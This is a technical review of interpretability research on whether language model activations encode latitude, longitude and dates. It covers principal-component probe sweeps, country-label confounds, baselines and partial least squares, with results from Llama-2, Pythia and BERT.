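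The distribution of death years could widen the gap further. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) divides the historical figures by year of death into five groups of nearly equal size. The earliest group spans more than 2,000 years, from about 935 BC to AD 1150, while the others span 200 to 240 years each. A probe can misdate an ancient figure by many centuries and greatly lower R² without moving that person far in the ranking.

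A high Spearman correlation at *k* = 12 would still show that the top 12 components contain much of the signal. A correlation of 0.8, for example, would correspond to an R² of about 0.66, leaving a third of the target's variance unexplained. The target's share of activation variance would then be at least 0.66 times the 12th component's share. If that component accounted for 1% of the variance, the minimum would be only 0.66%. The correlation could also come from something related to latitude, such as the country a place is in.

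The separation of entity types can explain a short delay before the coordinates appear, but not a slow rise over dozens or hundreds of components. Separating six types takes at most five directions. The format of the names may add another, because Gurnee and Tegmark moved the state or province to the front of about a quarter of the world names, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The historical figures are all people, so this explanation does not apply to them. Repeating the sweep on cities alone would be a simple test, but Gurnee and Tegmark do not report one.

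They do report a related result for songs, films and books. A probe trained without examples of one type still put items of that type in roughly the right order, but its errors grew considerably. They suspect that the predictions for the whole type shifted, since the types have different distributions over time. This fits with type and date both affecting the leading components.

### Why later components might add detail

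Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of the top-*k* results in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They study word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Their main assumption is that how often two places or two years occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the distance between them. They prove that if the places or years are also evenly spaced, each principal component is a wave across the map or timeline. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the broadest waves have the most variance, so they are the leading components.

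A linear probe adds these waves together to approximate a straight line, much like a Fourier series. For points on a periodic grid with *D* dimensions, Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the unexplained share of the coordinate's variance, which for large *r* shrinks as

$$\varepsilon^2(r) \sim r^{-1/D}$$

where *r* is the number of components. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline, where *D* is 1, and four times as many for a map, where *D* is 2.

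In the ideal case, if a timeline is treated as a loop, its first two components explain 61% of the variance in position and its first 20 explain 94%. On a timeline with two ends, the first component alone can explain nearly 99% if co-occurrence falls off slowly enough. That component is slightly curved but puts every year in the right order, so curvature of this kind can explain only a very small gap between Spearman correlation and R².

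Karkada and colleagues confirmed the predicted rate of improvement on embeddings trained on Wikipedia. In large language models, they found that the shapes of the leading components for months, years and US states agreed well with the theory, but they did not measure a decoding curve. Real lists of names should need more components than the theory suggests, because unrelated differences between the names take up places in the ranking of components.

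*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) supports the idea that Llama-2-7B's activations can vary systematically with a date along several directions, even though a probe for the year needs only one. It reuses Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates and US places, but its probe can fit flexible functions of the date instead of predicting only the date itself. In the layer 16 activations, it found several such functions of release date, each with its own linear readout.

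### A rerun with 300 components

Barenholtz repeated the probes for world places and historical figures on Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, mainly to compare the models with static word vectors. Because those vectors have 300 entries, Barenholtz also reduced the models' activations to 300 principal components, fitted on the training names. The scores come from 6,690 held-out places and 7,316 held-out figures. "Order within countries" is the correlation between predictions and true values after subtracting each country's average from both. The measure for centuries is calculated the same way.

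| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | R², death year | Order within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, full | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, 300 components | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B, full | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 300 components | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

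For Llama-2-7B, the leading 300 components are about 7% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, yet preserve 97% to 99% of the full probe's R². If places and dates had no relation to the variance ranking, 300 components would preserve only around 7%. This is good evidence that the readable information is concentrated in the high-variance part of the activation. The result puts an upper limit on the number of components needed, but finding the minimum would require testing other values of *k*. The full probe's ridge penalty may also hide some information in the low-variance components.

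Keeping only the leading components weakens the predicted ordering of places within a country much more. The squared correlation gives the share of within-country variance that the predictions can account for. In Llama-2-7B, this share falls from 12% to 8% for latitude and from 5% to 3% for longitude, a loss of roughly a third of the local detail that the full probe recovers. The full probe recovers less local detail from Pythia, and between a fifth and a third of it is lost.

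A probe that loses the ability to order places within countries has almost the same R² as before, because differences within countries make up only 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% in longitude. The full Llama-2 probe explains about 12% of the within-country variance in latitude, which is 0.5% of the total variance, so losing this ability entirely would lower R² by about 0.005.

These results suggest that fine geographic detail depends more on later components than coarse location does, as the wave theory would predict. The differences are small, and Barenholtz gives no confidence intervals for them, but the local ordering gets worse for both coordinates in both models. Order within continents also declines in Llama-2-7B, from 0.80 to 0.77 for latitude and from 0.50 to 0.45 for longitude.

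Even the full probe may miss much of the local detail, because its training mostly rewards getting the country right. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that country membership linearly predicts and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. It is unknown how much of this extra detail lies in the first 300 components.

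Death years don't allow a comparable test, because differences between centuries account for 99.6% of their variance and even the full probe hardly orders people within a century.

### How much variance a fixed number of components holds

In many recent models, 300 components would account for only a modest share of the total variance. Li and Subramani counted the components needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance in activations for words in ordinary English sentences.

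| Model | Width | Middle layer, 50% / 70% / 90% | Final layer, 50% / 70% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 / 727 / 2,051 | 35 / 187 / 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 / 896 / 2,279 | 41 / 299 / 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 / 130 / 794 | 11 / 70 / 611 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 50 / 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 96 / 517 / 1,925 |

At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first 300 components hold just over half the variance, and reaching 90% takes half as many components as the model has dimensions. If Llama-2-7B's activations for place names had a similar spectrum, the coordinates would be far more concentrated in the leading components than the activations as a whole. This comparison is rough because place names vary less than the words of ordinary text, so their spectrum is probably steeper.

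The first *k* components can also hold very different shares of the variance at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first 64 hold less than half at the middle layer but more than half at the final one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the first component alone holds at least 90% at the middle layer.

Choosing components by their share of variance can discard the feature of interest. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to identify which of ten languages a word came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, probes on the components holding 98% of the variance had an accuracy of about 0.09, roughly chance. Probes on the remaining components, with 2% of the variance, reached at least 0.99. In two other families, OPT and XGLM, the high-variance components did about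 as well as the full activation at every layer.

This result may not carry over to latitude, because language is a property of the wording rather than of the world it describes. But it shows that even a very high variance threshold doesn't guarantee that the retained components contain a given feature. A fixed *k* would be safer where one or two components dominate, because it would also include the smaller components that follow them.

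### The habit of fixing *k*

Many researchers now choose a small number of components, *k*, in advance and treat it as a technical setting. Yao and colleagues used 64 components to study rhetorical questions in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and they give one of the more detailed justifications. They expect relatively few components to hold most of the task-relevant variation, and they note that the 64th explains well below 1% of the variance.

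The components after the 64th could together hold much of the variance, even though the 64th itself holds little. One dataset has 3,200 training questions, so as many as 3,135 components could follow the 64th. If these averaged 0.01% of the variance each, they would hold 31% together. Stopping at 64 components is easier to defend for the other dataset, because a full probe could easily memorise its 384 training questions.

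*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 16 components of Qwen3-1.7B by default. In a sweep from 4 to 64 components, the best accuracy at any layer varied by at most 5 percentage points for each target. Because the best layer was chosen separately for each number of components, this result may hide layers where a small number does badly. The sweep also ended at 64, so it does not show what the full activation would add.

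Both studies concern yes-or-no or categorical properties of text, for which a probe only has to put an item on the right side of a boundary. Predicting map coordinates requires finer distinctions. Four components might be enough to tell Europe from South America, while the order of towns within France could depend on components beyond the 300th. A *k* that works for refusal or rhetorical questions is therefore a poor guide to the number of components needed to predict coordinates.

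### Newer models and other world variables

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a top-*k* sweep for places, dates or object positions in a language model newer than Llama-2. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* extends the basic finding to current models that turn a text into a single vector, but it uses their output vectors rather than activations at internal layers.

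In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) report the closest result on object positions. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 household objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation with accuracy that rounds to 1.00 at all three layers tested. This task is much easier than recalling where a city is, because each sentence states the relation.

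Tehenan and colleagues report that three principal components explain nearly 100% of the variance, but this is the variance among the probes' weight vectors, not among the activations. The number of components had to be small because there were only a few vectors; once their average is subtracted, four vectors span at most three dimensions and six span at most five. The result therefore gives little information about how many leading components of the activations a probe would need.

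Within the three dimensions, the layer 24 directions for "in front" and "behind" are almost exact opposites, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite. In the full space they score only 0.11. The three components capture nearly all the differences between the weight vectors, so the gap probably comes from something the vectors share, which PCA removes when it subtracts their average. Tehenan and colleagues also projected the objects' activations onto a plane within the three dimensions and clustered them without labels. The clusters matched the true relations with a purity of 77.5%, which is not directly comparable with the probes' accuracy because clustering is harder than probing.

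*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to read horizontal and vertical position from small models that had learned to navigate grids of 16 or 25 squares. The probe directions for the two coordinates were nearly at right angles. The study used PCA to visualise the activations and compare models, but not to restrict the probes' input.

*State of Mind* (2026) shows what a fuller test could look like, though it studies a model of human brain activity and not a language model. It probes the model's 2,048-dimensional internal state using different numbers of leading components. In its forecasting test, 12 components recover half of the full probe's score, 48 recover 80%, and 96 recover 90%. Reading a person's brain state takes 128 components to reach 90%. On that second test, the top 32 components score 4.0%, compared with 1.5% for 32 random dimensions. The random baseline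 is needed because some of the success of a small number of components could simply reflect how much a probe can recover from any 32 directions.

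## Coordinates or membership: what the recovered components carry

A linear probe can predict a city's latitude even if the activations don't encode latitude. The activations might identify only the city's country, and the probe's weights could then assign a latitude to each country. In that case, the leading components would encode country labels, and the latitudes would come from the probe's training data.

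### How labels can imitate a coordinate

Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility about their own results. Suppose a model has a yes-or-no feature for each country *c*, with directions $u_c$ that are perpendicular and of length 1. Let $\phi_c$ be the country's average latitude, and give the probe the weights

$$w = \sum_c \phi_c u_c$$

For any place in country *c*, only that country's feature is active, so the probe predicts $\phi_c$, the centre of the country. This is enough for a high R². Barenholtz found that a predictor given only each place's true country reaches an R² of 0.96, and one given only a historical figure's century of death reaches 1.00 after rounding.

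The weights still define a single direction, but a top-*k* probe would recover it only gradually as *k* grows. With 200 equally common countries, the labels vary equally in 199 dimensions, so PCA would order those dimensions arbitrarily. The first 12 components would recover about 6% of the variance in latitude on average, and recovering half would take about 100. A top-*k* curve that rises early is therefore evidence against unrelated country labels. High scores with 300 components don't rule out such labels, because the held-out places come from 273 countries, whose labels span at most 272 dimensions.

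Labels for larger regions would need far fewer components. If places were spread evenly over a square map and labels divided it into 16 equal square cells, the labels would span at most 15 dimensions, yet the cell averages would explain 94% of the variance in latitude. A small *k* is thus compatible with pure membership, as long as the strongest labels are for regions rather than individual countries.

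Country labels could also produce regional components if neighbouring countries have similar directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how such an arrangement can arise. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each input is only a label, 1 if the word is present and 0 if absent, but the vectors for the 12 months still form a circle in their first two principal components because January appears more often with February and December than with August.

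Prieto and colleagues call such features presence-coding, and contrast them with value-coding features, from which a linear probe can read a real number such as a coordinate. To produce value-coding features, they trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous US cities. Given two cities, it had to output the direction from one to the other, such as north-west. No pair appeared twice, so co-occurrence could not shape the result. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions and replaced the other dimensions, over 90% of the total, with their average values, the network's accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.2%. Removing the coordinate directions instead reduced it to 22.4%.

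That network's task requires coordinates, but computing them may be much less useful for a language model. Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two cases by checking whether the geometry follows the features' co-occurrence. This test would not help much with real places, since nearby places also tend to occur together in text.

### Holding out countries, centuries and continents

Another test is to hide an entire country from the probe during training. If the model represented countries only as unrelated labels, the probe could not learn a weight for the missing country's direction. It would then predict roughly the same default position for every place in that country, regardless of the country's actual location.

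Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six of their lists. They scored it by proximity error, the fraction of all predictions that land closer to a place's true position than the prediction for that place does. Random guessing gives 0.5. The results for Llama-2-70B, averaged over blocks, are as follows.

| List | Block held out | Error with block in training | Error with block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
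| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubles but stays well below chance. The probes tend to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of labels with other boundaries could also explain it. If France is missing from the training data, for example, a label for western Europe would still put French places near Belgium and Spain.

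Holding out one century is an even easier test, because the probe is still trained on people who died shortly before or after it. Barenholtz held out much larger blocks, leaving out each of five continents in turn. Llama-2-7B's R² was then −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under a random split. When the Americas were held out, the median longitude error there was 152 degrees, almost halfway around the globe.

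For historical figures, Barenholtz held out each fifth of the death years in turn, and R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle fifths, close to the 101 years of a random split, but 509 years for the earliest fifth and 337 for the latest. The probe could therefore fill a gap in the timeline but not extend it. GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, showed the same pattern with larger errors, so filling a gap doesn't require a language model.

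These failures are evidence against a single latitude or longitude direction that a probe would find from any sample of places, but they don't rule one out. A probe trained without places in the Americas can predict longitude from any feature that separates Europe from Asia, such as language, and its training error won't reflect whether that direction fails elsewhere.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* does not train a probe, which limits what the training data can contribute. It takes a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late speeches, sums the differences between their vectors, and ranks all other items by how closely they align with the sum. A few pairs cannot supply a separate latitude for each of 200 countries, so any order among the remaining items must come from the embeddings. The method recovers meaningful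 chronological and spatial structure, which is hard to explain with unrelated labels but could still come from regional labels or similar vocabulary.

### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the real structure is between labels and coordinates, a "discretized hierarchical mesh". The model would have reference points, each with its own direction, at several scales, perhaps continents, countries and cities. It would represent a place as a weighted combination of the nearest points at each scale. They expect larger models to add more points and finer scales, such as neighbourhoods within cities.

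A mesh would use many dimensions but could still produce an early rise in the top-*k* curve. A continental reference point affects thousands of names in a list, so it can create a lot of variance, while a point for one district affects only a few. Coarse location would then appear in the leading components, and local detail much later. The wave theory predicts the same order, so the shape of the curve is not enough to distinguish a mesh from waves.

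Gurnee and Tegmark suggest finding the reference points with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary. Later work shows that the results would be hard to interpret. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a sparse autoencoder can represent a smooth curved surface with a small group of features that together span all of it. It can also tile the surface, with different features active in different regions. They found a mixture of the two in language models.

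The number of features an autoencoder allows to be active at once strongly affects how it represents a shape. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with a 512-feature dictionary on artificial data made by adding known shapes together in 128 dimensions. Compact groups of features appeared when about four could be active. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with many more, redundant features covered the same regions. Finding features for particular parts of the world would therefore not confirm the mesh conjecture, because the autoencoder could have cut a smooth map into pieces.

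### What word associations already recover

Static word vectors are a useful comparison because they summarise which words occur together without processing the name as a whole. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe. R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and from 0.42 to 0.57 for death years, depending on the set of vectors.

Averaged vectors can't distinguish two people with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out figures that have such a vector. Paired values are for latitude and longitude.

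| Input to the probe | R², coordinates | Median error, km | Order within countries | R², death year | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 |
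| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 |

With only 300 dimensions, the article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and Llama-2's on death years. However, Pythia's median distance error is half theirs at almost the same R², so it places most names far more accurately but makes some very large mistakes. Llama-2's median distance error is less than a third of theirs. The models also have a harder task because they have to identify which place or person a name refers to. The article vectors start with that information, and their training text, Wikipedia, is also the source of the lists.

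Barenholtz attributes most of the models' advantage to sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. In one test, replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. This replacement removes all the predicted differences within countries, so those differences were mostly error.

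Much of the probe's success also depends on information that the activations share with static word vectors. Barenholtz used these vectors to predict Llama-2's activations and subtracted the predictions. This removed a third or less of the activation variance but lowered R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect.

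Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy alone cannot distinguish a world model from word associations. None of this shows that language models lack a map, and Barenholtz explicitly does not claim that they do. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, word associations themselves form a map or timeline, so static vectors could also contain coordinates, not just labels, though the coordinates would be less precise than a language model's.

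The same theory suggests why such a coordinate might have high variance. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, and 1,000-dimensional word vectors still arranged the months in a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so they link neighbouring months indirectly. The more words share a hidden variable like this, the larger the corresponding eigenvalues. Many words could therefore together bring a coordinate into the leading components, even if none of them specifies a position.

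The geographic signal in static vectors comes from more than country names. When Barenholtz removed the 20 dimensions of GloVe that best capture country names, R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47. Removing dimensions based on random words of similar frequency lowered R² by 0.032. Most of the geographic information was still readable from the other 280 dimensions.

### Removing countries and centuries

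Barenholtz removed everything that country membership predicts. This improved the order within countries but reduced the overall R² for latitude and longitude to at most 0.01 in both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Removing the century similarly reduced the overall score for death years to near zero.

This result is weak evidence that the probes depended on labels, because a perfect map would give nearly the same one. If an activation contained a place's exact latitude, subtracting the country's average would leave only the place's difference from that average. The new R² could then be at most 0.04, the share of the variance in latitude that lies within countries. For death years, the limit would be 0.004.

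The order within countries is more informative, because an exact map would preserve it and country labels alone would give no order. In Llama-2, the correlation for latitude after the removal is 0.55, which accounts for 30% of the variance within countries. The activations therefore contain more than country membership, but the additional information could be smaller labels, such as provinces, which some names in the list include.

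Word associations explain part of this finer order as well. After Barenholtz also removed whatever static vectors could predict beyond the country, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. They stayed at 0.54 and 0.52 when the extra removal used random directions with the same variance. The order of figures within a century was already weak, at 0.13, and fell to 0.03.

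The share of variance that each removal takes out is a reverse R² for the labels, between a fifth and a quarter for countries and under 4% for centuries. Chance accounts for very little of either share, since the same number of random labels would explain about 1% of the variance in the training places and 0.1% in the training figures. Death year itself is unlikely to explain much more than century does, because the century almost entirely determines it.

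A share below 4% is compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that dates are among the top dozen components, because a component can rank highly with a small share. An average component of a 4,096-dimensional activation holds 0.024% of the variance. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first 240 components average about 0.2% each. With a similar spectrum, a timeline holding 1% of the variance could easily be in the top dozen.

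The low share rules out a leading component that is both very large and mostly about dates. If the first component held 10% of the variance, for example, death year could explain at most about 40% of that component's variance. Most of the variation among historical figures in the leading components must then come from something else, perhaps occupation or nationality.

The total also does not show whether the centuries form a timeline or a set of separate labels. The held-out figures come from 29 centuries, so separate labels could spread the 4% over 28 dimensions, averaging at most 0.14% each, while a timeline could put nearly all of it in one or two. PCA on the average activations for the 29 centuries would distinguish these cases, but Barenholtz does not report it.

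### A fair baseline for a top-*k* probe

*How High Is 0.6?* offers a way to judge how much of a probe's score comes from the model. It compares the score with a floor, the best R² that a restricted description of the input allows, and a ceiling, the best R² that the whole input allows. The difference between them is the headroom, and the probe's normalised score is the fraction of it that the probe recovers:

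$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

For the lists of names, the floor comes from a predictor that uses only counts of short letter sequences. The ceiling is unknown, so the study sets it to 1, which can only make a positive *U* smaller.

| List | Floor from spelling | *U*, Llama-2-7B | *U*, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
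| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films, books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts location surprisingly well, with an R² of 0.61 for world places, slightly higher than any of the averaged word vectors achieve. The models still explain most of the variance that these baselines leave unexplained for places, but much less of it for historical figures, even though the raw scores for the two lists are fairly similar.

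The ceiling matters when the data limit what a probe can find. *How High Is 0.6?* shows this in small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about 80% of the headroom in both cases, so the drop in R² doesn't imply that the model's representation got worse.

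The right baseline for a top-*k* probe depends on the question. To show that the first *k* components contain something beyond the names, the probe must beat the best simple baseline, however many dimensions that baseline uses. A fair test of whether the model concentrates location more than word statistics do uses a baseline with the same *k*, such as the first *k* components of static vectors for the same names.

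Barenholtz's results allow the second comparison at *k* = 300, the length of the GloVe vectors. Llama-2-7B's first 300 components close 74% of the gap between GloVe's score and a ceiling of 1 for latitude, 72% for longitude and 52% for death year. No one appears to have published a comparison between a language model and static vectors on the same names at smaller *k*, which would be the real test of the claim about leading components.

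The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. On the names with a Wikipedia article vector, the full Llama-2 probe recovers almost 80% of the headroom above GloVe for coordinates, but only about half of the headroom above the article vectors. For death years, the fraction falls from about 60% above GloVe to 10% or less above the article vectors. The model's input embeddings, averaged over the tokens in a name, are a useful intermediate baseline because they have the same width and training as the activations. For Llama-2, they reach an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for death year, so most of the model's improvement over static word vectors comes from processing in the layers.

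A direct comparison can also underestimate the leading components. They may lack spelling cues that the baseline has, and so score below the floor even when they add new information. A conditional probe avoids this by using the baseline and the *k* components together. Its gain over the baseline alone, divided by the headroom, measures only what the components add.

Each of these comparisons needs well over *k* training names. Karkada and colleagues found that the test error of a probe for historical years peaked when the number of components equalled the number of training items. In a sweep near that point, overfitting would look like missing information. Scoring the order within countries as well as R² at each *k* would show at which *k* the components begin to add information about position that country membership cannot supply.

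## Searching for the smallest subspace with supervision

A supervised method uses the latitudes or death years to choose its directions, and it usually finds a much smaller subspace than PCA. But the number of dimensions in that subspace doesn't measure how much of the activations' variance the feature accounts for. A supervised method can also easily fit noise, because it has thousands of directions to choose from.

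### Rank-constrained probes and control tasks

Hernandez and Andreas searched for the smallest sufficient subspace in two older language models, ELMo and BERT. They trained a linear projection to *d* numbers together with a small neural network that predicted the label from those numbers. They repeated this for every *d* from 1 to 32, then for 64, 128 and so on. For each layer, they reported the smallest *d* whose accuracy was within 0.05 of that layer's best.

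Their targets are grammatical. One is a word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, and another is the relation between two linked words, such as a verb and its subject, also with 45 labels. Each has a control task that uses the same labels but assigns them at random, with each word always getting the same tag. The table shows accuracy and the number of dimensions for BERT, whose activations have 768 entries.

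| BERT layer | Part of speech | Control | Relation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 81%, 4 | 77%, 26 | 83%, 6 | 47%, 256 |
| 1 | 84%, 5 | 80%, 128 | 88%, 6 | 43%, 256 |
| 4 | 88%, 6 | 80%, 128 | 90%, 5 | 38%, 256 |
| 8 | 88%, 7 | 75%, 256 | 90%, 5 | 25%, 64 |
| 12 | 85%, 10 | 68%, 256 | 88%, 6 | 20%, 24 |

In ELMo, the same two tasks took 3 to 6 dimensions, and their controls took 256 or 512.

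The controls are needed because a flexible network might memorise each word's label from a handful of numbers. If arbitrary tags had also fitted into five dimensions, the low count for real tags would have shown only how much the network can memorise. The controls also rule out that any task would fit into a small subspace because BERT's activations vary in so few dimensions. The counts of 256 are possible only because the network is nonlinear. A linear probe for 45 labels never needs more than 44 dimensions, since its predictions depend only on the differences between 45 weighted sums.

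A control task has to be hard enough to be useful. In a third task, finding the word that another word depends on, BERT's controls needed only 7 to 12 dimensions, compared with 13 to 20 for the real task. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control was too easy because it had only three labels. The fixed tolerance of 0.05 can also make the counts misleading, because it is a larger share of a low score. The relation control drops from 256 dimensions at layer 4 to 24 at layer 12, but its accuracy also drops, from 38% to 20%, so the smaller count doesn't show that the representation is more compact.

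Training seems to make grammatical features more compact. In a BERT with random weights, the part-of-speech probe on layer 1 was less accurate and needed 14 dimensions instead of 5. In many layers of the trained models, Hernandez and Andreas also found smaller subspaces inside the part-of-speech subspace. About half of its dimensions were enough to distinguish kinds of noun or kinds of verb.

### Partial least squares on a model's own answers

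For a single number such as latitude, a rank-constrained linear probe always gives a dimension count of 1. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) instead uses partial least squares (PLS), which adds directions one at a time and so, like PCA, gives a curve of score against number of components.

The procedure starts with a table of activations *X* and a list of target values *y*, both with their means subtracted.

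1. Compute the covariance of each activation entry with the target. Scaled to length 1, these covariances form the first direction, $w = X^\top y / \|X^\top y\|$.
2. Project every activation onto that direction to get a score for each item, $t = Xw$.
3. Regress the target on the score, and keep the coefficient.
4. Subtract from *X* and from *y* everything that the score linearly predicts.
5. Return to the first step with what remains, until there are *k* components.

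The prediction is the sum of the *k* scores multiplied by their coefficients.

Heinzerling and Inui took 1,000 popular entities for each of six properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the entity's name, 30% of the way through the layers. They chose that layer based on editing experiments on birth years, so other layers might give different dimension counts.

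The probe is trained to predict the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong, such as a date in the wrong century. This tests what the activation holds better than predicting the true value would, because the model's factual errors don't count against the probe. The question also mentions the property before the name appears, so the activation may already encode that property more strongly. Names presented without a question, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, lack this cue, so a probe might need more components for them.

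Two controls check for overfitting. One shuffles the answers among the entities, and the other replaces the activations with random ones. Neither produced a predictive subspace. These controls matter more for PLS than for PCA, because PLS can find a direction that fits almost any set of answers in its training data. If an activation's 5,120 entries were independent random numbers, a single PLS component would fit about 84% of the variance in 1,000 arbitrary answers, but the fit would not carry over to new entities.

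### How many components the six properties need

The first four columns of numbers are for Llama-2-13B, which has a width of 5,120. The last column gives the range across all four models.

| Property | Peak R² | Components at peak | For 80% of peak | For 95% of peak | For 95%, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2–6 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 2–4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3–5 |
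| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 5–6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3–4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |

Two to six components are enough to reach 95% of the peak score in every case, and two or three are enough to reach 80%. The small counts for elevation are not very informative, because even the best score is low. One component is too few for most properties. In Llama-2-13B, for example, the first component explains roughly half of the variance in birth year and less than 41% of the variance in latitude.

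The thresholds are relative to each model's peak, so needing fewer components does not always mean a model has a more compact representation. Falcon needs two components for birth year and Llama-2-13B needs four, but Falcon's peak is only 0.75. Llama-2-13B already reaches at least 0.73 with its first two components, and the later ones take it above Falcon's peak.

Heinzerling and Inui also fitted regressions on principal components to the same activations and answers, and the resulting curves rise much more slowly than those for PLS. They estimate that the PCA subspaces have 50 to 100 dimensions and the PLS subspaces 2 to 17, and conclude that PLS gives a tighter upper limit on the complexity of the representation. They acknowledge that even the PLS subspaces are larger than necessary, because a year needs only one dimension.

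### Why one number takes several components

A finished PLS probe is one direction, and later components only correct the first one, so a second component does not show that a feature has a second dimension. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) demonstrate this in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, using artificial targets on GloVe word vectors. Agreement between the PLS weights and the least-squares weights rose from about 0.69 with one component to at least 0.98 with ten, although the later components recovered no new direction related to the target.

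The number of corrections depends on the variances of the principal components that carry the feature. Let $v_j$ be the variance of principal component *j* and $\rho_j$ its correlation with the target. With unlimited data, the R² of *k* PLS components is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{PLS}}(k) = \max_{P} \sum_j \rho_j^2\left[1 - P(v_j)^2\right]$$

where *P* can be any polynomial of degree at most *k* with $P(0) = 1$. A principal component contributes its full squared correlation if *P* is zero at its variance. With one PLS component, *P* is a straight line and can be zero at only one variance. If 100 principal components carried latitude and all had the same variance, a single PLS component would therefore recover it completely. If they had three different variances, three PLS components would always be enough.

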